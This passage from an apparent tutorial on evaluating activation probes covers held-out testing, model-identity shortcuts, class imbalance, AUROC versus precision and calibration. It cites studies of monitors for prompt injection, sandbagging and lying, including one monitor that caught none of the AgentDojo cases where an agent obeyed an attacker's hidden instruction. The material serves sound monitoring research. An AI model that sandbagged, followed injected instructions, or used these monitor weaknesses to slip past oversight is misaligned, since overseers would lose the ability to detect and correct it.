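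The probe could have used the source of a prompt, but that doesn't prove it did. Fomin tried removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. If the probe had been using them only as a shortcut, the leave-one-dataset-out score should have improved. Instead, it fell by 1.75 points overall, rising 21.4 points on one collection of attacks and falling 34.4 on another. Some of the directions that identify a dataset apparently also help detect attacks. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either, and the best gained 0.7 points.

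Such a gap can have causes other than a shortcut. The held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that was absent from the probe's training data, in which case the probe lacks relevant training rather than relying on the wrong cue. The scoring may also contribute. An AUROC requires both positive and negative examples, so an entirely malicious dataset has no AUROC of its own. Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds, and each round had its own probe. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank prompts well.

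Leaving out a dataset also exposes a shortcut without preventing the probe from learning it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes that grade language learners' writing, where the exam topic often reveals the learner's level. Fomin warns that if the datasets all come from people using similar methods, the test will understate how much performance drops in actual use.

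Other detectors show similar losses. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful sequences of actions by *agents*, which are language models that use tools such as email or a payment system. They compared the probes with guard models, which are separate language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100. It combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over the two classes.

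| Detector | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| best guard model, not retrained | 62.3 | 61.1 |

The linear probe's lead over the best guard model shrank from 18.4 points to 1.5. Most of its advantage seems to have come from training on examples from the same benchmarks.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, retrained a whole language model, rather than training a probe, to report whether it had lied, and tested it on types of lie held out of training. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the types included in training and only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Transfer depended on surface similarity. Training on false denials of one ability helped the model detect its deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help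 it detect lies told in role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the role-play labels may be wrong, since a persona can change what a model believes, as with Gemini and Qwen. They also had GPT-5 review the labels, and it changed about a quarter of them. A detector can fail to transfer between two datasets because they use the same label for different things.

Probes sometimes transfer well to unseen datasets. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on one dataset to detect claims that a supplied document doesn't support, then tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, even though the training data included summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that no detector was consistently best across datasets,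 models and tasks, and that elaborate methods often did no better than a linear probe.

### Model identity as a shortcut

When the data come from several language models, a probe can also learn to recognise which model they came from. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, using detectors of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Their detectors used embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) rather than the activations of the model that wrote the text. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts when texts from different models were mixed together, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model.

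Lin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with an *honest-against-honest test*, in which they gave the detectors honest texts from two different models. A real lie detector should have done no better than chance, because there was no deception to detect, but theirs distinguished the two groups with high accuracy. A different method, based on whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of the deception with 5% false alarms, so the failure of the embedding detectors doesn't mean that sandbagging is undetectable.

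Model identity can inflate a score even when every model contributes examples of every label. Suppose models 1 and 2 in the running example refused more often than the other four.

| | Refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| models 1 and 2 | 30 | 162 |
| models 3 to 6 | 6 | 378 |

A classifier that flagged every response from models 1 and 2, and no others, would flag 83% of the refusals and 30% of the reasoning responses. Its AUROC would be 0.77, counting ties as half, although it detects nothing about refusal. Within any one model, it would give every response the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The team should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each model and average the results.

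Rathmayr and colleagues used data from six language models, whose rates of unsupported answers ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled data, but its AUROC averaged 0.857 when computed separately for each model.

The team can also run its own version of the honest-against-honest test by checking whether the probe's refusal score separates model 1's reasoning responses from model 3's. If it does, the score depends partly on which model is responding, or on some other difference between the two sets of responses, such as their length.

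### The leave-one-model-out procedure

*Leave-one-model-out* testing trains the probe on all language models but one and tests it on the one left out. For the team's six models, the procedure is:

1. Set aside all 100 responses from one model.
2. Choose the layer, token position, threshold and any other settings using only the other five models. To compare settings, leave out each of the five in turn and keep the settings with the best average.
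3. Train a new probe with those settings on all 500 responses from the five models.
4. Score it once on the 100 responses set aside.
5. Repeat for every model and report all six scores, not just their average.

If the six models answered the same prompts, holding out only a model leaves every test prompt in the training data, paired with the other models' responses. The team can avoid this by holding out some prompts as well. With 100 shared prompts, it would train on five models' responses to 80 of them (400 responses) and test on the sixth model's responses to the other 20.

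Researchers often break the rule in step 2. For the model Phi-4-mini, Frank reported a score of 99.0% at the layer that did best on the held-out topics, and 83.3% averaged over a band of layers fixed in advance. For six of the eight models, the two scores were within 6 points of each other. The best-layer score is too optimistic for the reason Kazei gave about picking the best layer. The team's score would also be too optimistic if the team chose a layer by looking at the model it was supposed to have set aside.

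Preprocessing can leak information too. Most researchers standardise activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The strictest approach is to calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone, as Sharma and colleagues did in their main experiments. Operations that use one response at a time, such as averaging over its tokens, don't leak information because they involve no other data.

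The team may also standardise with unlabelled activations from the held-out model, if it would have these before using the probe in practice. It can then claim only that the probe works on a new model after someone has collected a batch of that model's responses. No step before the final scoring may use the held-out model's labels.

Adjusting a probe with unlabelled data from a new model can also make it less accurate. Suppose refusals score around 1 and other responses around 0, and half the training responses are refusals. The average score is 0.5, and the probe's boundary lies there. If the new model refuses only 10% of the time, its average score is 0.1. Centring its scores on that average moves the boundary to 0.1, where a little noise will make the probe classify many non-refusals as refusals.

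A good leave-one-model-out score doesn't rule out confounds that all the models share. If all six models begin their refusals with "Sorry", a probe that detects that opening will pass the test on each one.

### Models whose activations don't match

The team's six variants of one base model can share a probe, but unrelated models can't. An activation has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the weights of a probe trained on one model can't even be multiplied with the other's activations.

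A probe trained on one model can fail on another even if their activations have the same length, because each model's axes are an arbitrary result of its training. Suppose that activations had two numbers, and that model A represented refusing as $(1, 0)$ and model B as $(0, 1)$. A probe for A with weights $w = (1, 0)$ would score a refusal by A as 1 and a refusal by B as 0, although both models represent refusing equally clearly. More generally, if B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, with $h_B = R\,h_A$, then the correct weights for B are $Rw$. In Frank's experiments, directions for political sensitivity taken from one model didn't work on another.

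There are several ways around this, and they support different claims.

| Approach | What it requires from the new model | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| shared summary features | activations | one classifier works on both models |
| learned alignment | unlabelled activations, paired with another model's | one classifier works after a translation step |
| refitting the recipe | activations and labels | the method works on both models, though no single classifier does |
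| a separate observer model | text only | the text contains enough information |

Researchers can convert every model's activations into a summary of the same size. *ActMap* (2026) does this to estimate how reliable an answer is, and its classifiers work well on the kind of data they were trained on. But the paper names transfer as its main limitation, because the boundary between reliable and unreliable answers varies across tasks, models and model sizes. The same summary values may therefore indicate a reliable answer for one task or model and an unreliable answer for another.

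**Learned alignment.** LOTUS also compresses the activations of different models to the same size, 896 numbers per response. Sharma and colleagues then learned a linear map between the summaries of two models. Let $t_i$ be the new model's summary of an unlabelled response $i$, and $s_i$ the original model's summary of the paired response. They chose the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert M t_i - s_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$$

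The second term keeps the entries of $M$ small so that $M$ doesn't overfit the pairs. To classify a response from the new model, they applied the original classifier to $M t$. The table gives AUROCs on the new model.

| Original → new model | Dataset | Trained on the new model | Transferred with alignment | Transferred without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
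| Qwen → Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama → Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Without alignment, the classifier was at or below chance on one dataset and not much better on the other. With alignment, it scored within 2 to 6 points of a classifier trained on the new model's own labels. This is good evidence that a classifier can transfer between model families, but the test covered only two models of about the same size and one property, whether an answer is wrong.

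*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) mapped one model's activations into another's and had the second model write answers from them. This worked only near the last layer. In one direction, moving the map back by one more layer reduced accuracy from 58% to 0%. LOTUS reads layers 15 to 23, well before the end of either model, but still transfers. The results may be compatible, because writing correct answers requires nearly everything in the activation to survive the mapping, while a classifier needs only the few directions it uses.

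A learned map between two models needs its own controls. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) fit its map on one set of data and measured how similar the models were on another. It also compared the map with an untrained network of the same design. Without this comparison, some of the apparent transfer could come from the network's structure rather than from what it learned about the two models.

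Frank and Fomin each trained a new probe for every model, following the same steps. This is the most common way to test on "several models", but each probe is trained on labels from the model it is tested on, so the results don't show how well an existing probe would work on a new model. As with the refitted probes in the previous section, the same steps may also produce a different rule for each model. Fomin always tested on an unseen dataset. On the InjecAgent dataset, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

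Rathmayr and colleagues avoided the problem by having one fixed model, the observer, read the finished text of every other model. The probe uses the observer's activations, so the axes are always the same, and it can check text from models whose activations are secret. But the probe can then detect only what a reader could get from the text. If two models write the same denial of a hidden goal and only one is lying, as in the first section, the observer's activations are identical for both. An observer is therefore suitable for checking whether a document supports an answer, but not for detecting a state that doesn't show in the text.

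### Seen and unseen models on the same test

A probe may score low on a held-out model because it wasn't trained on that model's data, or because the model is difficult for any probe. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing two probes on the same responses, one trained with that model's data and one trained without it.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used such a paired design in *The Truncation Blind Spot* to study detectors of machine-written text. The detectors use two features of the text, how predictable it is and how varied its wording is, and don't use activations. Ground truth is available because the researchers know which texts a machine wrote. For each of six language models, the researchers compared a detector trained on all six with one trained on the other five, using the same amount of training data and the same test texts.

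Subtracting the second AUROC from the first gives one difference $d$ per model. The interval for the average difference is

$$\bar{d} \pm 2.57 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{6}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the six differences and 2.57 is the multiplier for a 95% interval based on six values. For one type of classifier, the average was −0.0044, with an interval from −0.0063 to −0.0025, so the detectors did very slightly better without the tested model's data. For two other types, there was no clear difference. The benchmark has 1.8 million machine-written texts, but the calculation uses only six numbers, one per model.

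These results don't show that activation probes would transfer as well. Predictability and variety mean the same thing whichever model wrote the text, but the same position in an activation vector can represent different things in different models.

Rathmayr and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their observer. Removing one text-writing model from the training data, while keeping the amount of data the same, changed the average AUROC by only +0.002 to +0.004. But their dataset contains answers from all six models to every prompt, so the removed model's test prompts were still in the training data. After they removed those prompts too, the average change was −0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to +0.013. They conclude that testing on an unseen model lowers the average AUROC by at most about 0.02, but they don't conclude that it has no effect.

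### Six models are a sample of six

In a simpler test, the team collects 50 refusals and 50 reasoning responses from each of its six models and runs the leave-one-model-out procedure. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Held-out model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The mean is 0.84. If the team treats the 600 responses as independent, the standard error is

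$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{600}} \approx 0.015$$

which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03. If it treats the six models as the sample, it uses the standard deviation of the six accuracies, 0.142:

$$2.57 \times \frac{0.142}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.15$$

The interval now runs from 0.69 to 0.99, which is five times as wide as before. The narrow interval shows how precisely the team has measured these six models. The wide one is for the average over the larger population of models that these six came from, so it is the relevant interval if the team wants to claim that its method works on language models in general.

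Collecting 1,000 responses per model instead of 100 would reduce the half-width only from 0.149 to about 0.145, because nearly all the variation is between models. Testing twelve models with the same spread would reduce it to 0.09.

The probe's performance on a single new model is even more uncertain, because that model may be far from the average. The usual formula for a single new value multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1 + 1/6}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/6}$, which gives ±0.39. The lower end of the interval is 0.45, below chance.

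These formulas assume that accuracies follow a bell curve, which is doubtful here. Accuracy is close to 0.9 on five models and close to chance on one, so the mean of 0.84 doesn't describe any of them. Reporting all six scores and saying that the probe failed on one of the six models would be more informative. The six scores also aren't fully independent, since any two of the probes share four of their five training models.

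The same widening appears in published data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) uses 36 training runs to test whether a classifier can identify the subject matter on which a model was fine-tuned. One version of the classifier had an accuracy of 0.639, with an interval of 0.499 to 0.778 when the calculation treated runs as independent and 0.417 to 0.861 when it allowed for clusters of related runs.

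Related models reduce the effective sample further. If the accuracies of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ models are worth about

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. Fomin's results suggest that relatives do behave alike. The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out was 15.4 and 16.5 points on the two Qwen models, compared with 8.4 on Llama and 8.0 on Gemma. (The Qwen models were also the smallest, which could be the reason.)

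The team's six models share a base, so even six scores above 0.9 would support a claim only about other variants of that base. To claim more, the team would have to hold out whole families, training on every variant of some base models and testing on the variants of another. The sample size would then be the number of families. With only two families, the multiplier in the confidence interval would rise from 2.57 to 12.7, making the interval so wide that the test could show little beyond an outright failure.

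### When the probe fails on a new model

The probe's accuracy of 0.55 on model 4 could mean that this model has no internal state corresponding to refusal. It could also have several less interesting explanations, most of which the team can check.

The threshold may be wrong. If all of model 4's scores are shifted upwards, the probe will flag nearly everything and be right about half the time, even if every refusal still outscores every reasoning response. Computing the AUROC within model 4 would detect this, because a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking. Fomin's result of 0% on InjecAgent is ambiguous in the same way. That dataset contains only malicious prompts, so the result shows only that every score was below 0.5. The attacks might still have scored higher than harmless prompts.

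The team may be reading from the wrong layer or token position. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used the same method on six models. On five of them the probe worked best in the middle or later layers, but on Nemotron3-49B it was near chance in all but the first few layers. The paper therefore also reports results for that model with the score averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. The best position can also vary between datasets on a single model. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe caught 43% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token before the reply. On another dataset, LLMail, the same change of position reduced the share caught from 71% to 29%.

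The direction may also differ, as it did between Qwen and Llama before alignment. The team can check this by refitting the probe on labelled responses from model 4 and scoring it on other responses from the same model. If accuracy rises to 0.90, model 4 represents something that distinguishes its refusals, though this could be a confound rather than the state.

If the refitted probe also fails, the labels may be wrong. Model 4 might decline requests by giving vague answers that the team labelled "reasoning". Its activations might also encode refusal in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or 100 responses might be too few to find the direction. The team can try other layers, positions and types of classifier, but it should use some of model 4's responses to choose among them and keep the rest for a single final test. If that test fails, the team can conclude only that these probes, with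 these labels, didn't find the state in model 4.

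## Class imbalance and rare states

The team's probe matched 558 of the 600 labels, a reported accuracy of 93%. Because 540 of the labels were "reasoning", a program that always output "reasoning" without reading any activations would have an accuracy of 90%. The probe matched 18 more labels than this *majority-class baseline*.

The baseline also makes accuracies hard to compare between models. Kazei trained probes on three models to tell refusals from wrong answers.

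| Model | Always guess the more common class | Probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 89.4% | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 83.9% | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 95.8% | 3.9 |

The probe on Llama had the highest accuracy but improved least over guessing, because Llama refused far more often than it gave a wrong answer.

### Two probes with the same accuracy

The team could report 93% with either probe A or probe B. The first three rows show how many responses of each kind the two probes classify correctly.

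| | Total | Always "reasoning" | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning | 540 | 540 | 537 | 504 |
| refusal | 36 | 0 | 18 | 33 |
| adversarial | 24 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| accuracy | | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| balanced accuracy | | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| macro-F1 | | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Always answering "reasoning" gets all of one class right and none of the other two, so its balanced accuracy is one third.

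Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account, through *precision*, the share of a probe's alarms that are correct. Suppose probe A outputs "adversarial" 5 times and is right 3 times, while probe B outputs it 38 times and is right 21 times. Their precisions are 60% and 55%. The *F1* score for a class combines precision with recall (the true positive rate):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

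For probe B and the adversarial class, this is 0.68. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across all classes. A classifier that always answers "reasoning" has an F1 of 0.95 for that class and zero for the others, so its macro-F1 is 0.32.

Both averages give a rare class as much weight as a common one. Bogdan and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.71 for their probe, which sorts sentences into eight functions. Sentences that carry out a computation made up 32.7% of their data, while sentences that state the final answer made up only 0.7%, probably about 20 sentences. Each category still contributes an eighth of the score.

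Probe B does better on both averages, but it misclassifies 36 of the reasoning responses, compared with 3 for probe A. A company that blocked every flagged response might prefer A. The right metric depends on what the probe's user wants to know.

| Metric | Question | Depends on prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | What share of all responses does the probe get right? | yes |
| balanced accuracy | What would that share be if all classes were equally common? | no |
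| recall | What share of the cases does the probe catch? | no |
| precision | What share of the alarms are correct? | yes |
| macro-F1 | How well does the probe combine recall and precision, averaged over classes? | yes |
| AUROC | How often does a positive example outscore a negative one? | no |

### How prevalence governs precision

The team's data include 24 adversarial responses because the team searched for attacks. In actual use, the state's *prevalence*, the share of cases in which it is present, might be one in a thousand.

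Suppose a probe with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 monitors a million responses, 1,000 of them adversarial. It catches 900 of the adversarial responses. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms are correct, a precision of 8.3%.

In general, with prevalence $\pi$, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

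$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

| Prevalence | Precision of the same probe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and points out that researchers can use it to predict precision at a prevalence they haven't tested. The prediction assumes that the two rates stay the same, but they may change because real traffic contains kinds of harmless text that the test set lacked.

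At a prevalence of 0.1%, this probe would need a false positive rate below about 0.09% for more than half its alarms to be correct. The rate must be even lower when a probe checks the same task repeatedly, as it might for an agent that takes many steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, and 64% over twenty.

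Low precision is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a closer look. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first stage that uses little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a check that uses more. In the example above, the second stage would read only 1.1% of the responses, which would include 90% of the adversarial ones. If it had the same error rates as the probe but made its errors independently, it would confirm 810 real cases and about 100 false ones, a precision of 89%. In practice, both stages may misclassify the same unusual responses.

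### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC measures how often a positive example outscores a negative one, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. In the first section's scoring table, four of the ten responses were refusals and six were answers, and the AUROC was 0.875. If each answer appeared 100 times, there would be 600 answers, but a refusal would outscore an answer just as often, and the AUROC would still be 0.875.

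| Threshold | Recall | Precision with 6 answers | Precision with 600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 67% | 2.0% |

The AUROC is still 0.875, but precision has fallen sharply at the two lower thresholds. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, so it would show this drop.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses AUROC as 1 minus the average share of negative examples that outscore a positive one. Even an AUROC of 0.98 therefore means that, on average, 2% of negatives outscore a positive. In a million responses with 1,000 positives, that is about 20,000 negatives.

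AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including those too high for practical use. Suppose 2% of the negatives score higher than every positive, and the other 98% score lower than every positive. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the classifier detects none of the positives.

Many researchers therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for imbalanced data. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) argues for using it to evaluate predictions of new connections in a network. If the network has millions of members, a method with an AUROC of 0.99 could still produce several million false positives for each true positive.

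McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule. They prove that correcting any one mistake in the ranking of neighbouring examples raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas AUPRC rises more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. Whether that is desirable depends on how someone will use the scores, not on imbalance alone. This is compatible with the argument about networks, where the user will look only at the highest-scoring pairs, and the team's alarms are a similar case. But AUPRC still averages over thresholds that the team won't use, and according to *Resolving power* (2023), a measured precision-recall curve is imprecise when the sample is small and the imbalance strong. With only 24 adversarial responses, the team would learn more from a result at the false positive rate it can tolerate.

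### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows how much such a result can add to AUROC. The study used 12 small models and fitted each detector of harmful requests to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. Another adjusts that direction so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones as often as possible. A third scores each prompt by the angle between its activation and a fitted direction. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

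| Method | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| adjusted direction | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| difference of averages | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| angle | 0.962 | 0.607 |

The AUROCs differ by 0.02 and look interchangeable, but the best method misses about 20% of harmful prompts and the worst about 39%.

ShieldGemma, a publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but a true positive rate of only 0.304. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.994 and a true positive rate of 0.932, so good performance at this threshold is possible.

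A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a large drop in the true positive rate. Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-tuned version's own direction, but the true positive rate was 0.175, compared with 0.751.

The true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate are less precise than the AUROCs. The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows only seven false alarms, and the threshold depends on a handful of high-scoring prompts. For one version of Qwen2.5, the 95% interval for the true positive rate ran from 0.455 to 0.840, while the interval for AUROC ran from 0.975 to 0.986. The averages over 12 models are steadier, but all 12 were tested on the same prompts.

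Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting a result at a low false positive rate alongside AUROC and stating which harmless examples set the threshold. The choice matters because harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, raise the threshold.

Gao found the same gap with monitors that combined activations and text features. On two datasets, the monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but caught only 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds meant to allow a 5% false positive rate. The actual false positive rates were 0.7% and 2.4%, so the thresholds were stricter than intended, which explains some of the misses.

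A third test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter hidden instructions from an attacker. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Scoring by case was harder than scoring by attempt, because each case combined up to ten attempts and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

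Training a probe for the thresholds that matter can help, even if its AUROC falls. On the refusal dataset, Gao optimized a probe's ranking only for false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This is weak evidence for the method, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for a 5% limit caught fewer refusals than the original probe.

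### Class weights, resampling and balanced test sets

Suppose the team discovers that it has probe A, which misses most of the adversarial responses. It could retrain the probe with *class weights*, which multiply the penalty for each training example. A common choice is

$$\text{weight of a class} = \frac{\text{number of examples}}{\text{number of classes} \times \text{examples in the class}}$$

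This gives weights of 0.37 for reasoning, 5.56 for refusal and 8.33 for adversarial responses. An adversarial response now counts as much as 22.5 reasoning responses, and each class has the same total weight.

The team could instead *resample*, by discarding reasoning responses or by copying the rare ones. In an ideal probe, weighting and resampling both mainly move the threshold, as Williams explains with the formula for log odds:

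$$\ln\frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid h)}{P(\text{reasoning} \mid h)} = \ln\frac{p(h \mid \text{refusal})}{p(h \mid \text{reasoning})} + \ln\frac{36}{540}$$

Only the last term depends on how common the classes are in training. Balancing the classes changes it from −2.7 to 0 for every response, so the ranking of responses stays the same. If the original probe gave a 1 in 16 chance of refusal rather than reasoning, the balanced probe would give 1 in 2. The team might get much the same result by lowering the threshold of probe A. It would have to correct the balanced probe's probabilities before using them at the original prevalence.

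With very few positive examples, the choice of training data also affects the ranking. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests probes for spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, keeping all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. For the linear probes, weighting the penalties worked better than resampling. Discarding negatives to balance a tiny dataset therefore seems to be a mistake, at least on these tasks. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the dishonest answers came from MASK, where some apparent lies may be role-play.

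Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam messages modelled on the real ones. Doubling the positives with these messages helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Performance fell when they generated ten or twenty times as many, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated messages.

| Method | What changes in training | What the reported score can hide |
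|---|---|---|
| class weights | mistakes on rare classes cost more | extra false alarms, if the team reports only recall |
| discarding common examples | the probe learns from fewer ordinary cases | false alarms on the kinds of case discarded |
| copying or generating rare examples | the probe learns from the same few cases repeatedly | how few distinct cases there are |
| balanced test set | nothing | precision at the real prevalence |

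Accuracy on a balanced test set is easy to interpret because guessing gets 50%, but the classifier may be used where far fewer than half of cases are positive. Kazei tested a refusal probe for Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions from PopQA, using equal numbers of refusals and other responses, and the probe was 86% accurate. In the full sample, the model refused only 39 of 2,264 questions. If the probe made mistakes equally often on both classes, only about 10% of the questions it flagged in the full sample would be ones the model refused.

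### Resampling inside each fold

The team must split its data before it resamples. Suppose it first copies the 24 adversarial responses until there are 540 of them, then divides everything into five folds. Each response now has 22 or 23 copies, so nearly every copy in a test fold will have duplicates in the training folds. A probe that has only memorised the 24 responses could score close to 100% on the adversarial class. Generated examples cause the same problem if a training example is a paraphrase of a test response.

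The safe order is to set aside each test fold first and resample only the other four. If the team generates new examples, it should base them only on responses in the training folds. The test folds then keep their original class proportions, so false alarms still show up in the test results.

Discarding examples of the common class before the split changes the prevalence in the test folds, so the team would have to recalculate precision for the original prevalence. It doesn't, however, put copies of the same example in both the training and test folds.

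### Imbalance that differs between models

When models differ in how often each class occurs, a classifier can predict the class from the model's identity, as in the previous section. On PopQA, Kazei found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of questions and Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%. In a dataset with equal numbers of responses from both, a rule that labelled every Llama response a refusal would catch 97% of refusals and wrongly flag 27% of other responses, giving an AUROC of 0.85.

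Ordinary class weights don't remove this shortcut. In the previous section's example, labelling every response from models 1 and 2 a refusal caught 83% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 30% of the reasoning responses. Giving the two classes equal total weight doesn't change either percentage, so the rule's weighted accuracy would be 77%, compared with 50% for always guessing one class.

The choice of metric can also favour the models that refuse often. In simulations, McDermott and colleagues combined two groups in which 5% and 1% of examples were positive, then repeatedly made the change to the ranking that most improved the overall score. Optimising AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but optimising AUPRC mainly helped the group with more positives and, in one version, made the ranking within the other group worse. A team that picks a layer by its AUPRC on pooled data could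 therefore choose one that works mainly on the models that refuse most.

The team can break the link between model and label by weighting each combination of the two separately. If the 30 refusals from models 1 and 2 get the same total weight as the six from the other models, each of the six counts five times as much, and together they carry half the weight given to refusals. A model that never refused has no refusals to weight, so the team would have to find prompts that it does refuse.

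## Calibration of probabilities and thresholds

Class weights change what a probe's output means. In the previous section, balancing the classes turned a 1 in 16 chance of refusal into 1 in 2, although the probe had no new information about the response. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses probes trained with balanced weights or extra copies of the rarer class, so it treats their outputs as scores rather than probabilities.

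Someone who uses a refusal probe may want it to rank refusals above other responses. They may also want correct probabilities, so that the model really does refuse in 90% of the cases scored 0.9. Or they may need a threshold that flags only an intended share of harmless cases, such as 1%. A probe can do one of these well and the others badly. Suppose it gives these scores to 1,000 held-out responses:

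| Responses | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | refusal | 0.99 |
| 200 | refusal | 0.97 |
| 300 | answer | 0.92 |
| 300 | answer | 0.88 |

Every refusal scores higher than every answer, so the AUROC is 1. But if the scores were calibrated, 92% of the responses scored 0.92 would be refusals, and none are. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 600 answers as refusals, while a threshold of 0.95 flags every refusal and no answers.

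Conversely, a probe's probabilities can be correct on average even if it can't distinguish refusals from other responses. In the running example, 36 of the 600 responses are refusals, so a probe that always outputs 0.06 matches the overall refusal rate but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any predictor that always outputs the overall rate.

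### Calibration error and the Brier score

The team can check a probe's probabilities by sorting the responses into bins by predicted probability and comparing each bin's average prediction with its share of refusals. The *reliability table* below uses invented numbers for the 600 responses.

| Average stated probability | Responses | Refusals | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
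| 0.30 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses $n_b$ in each bin:

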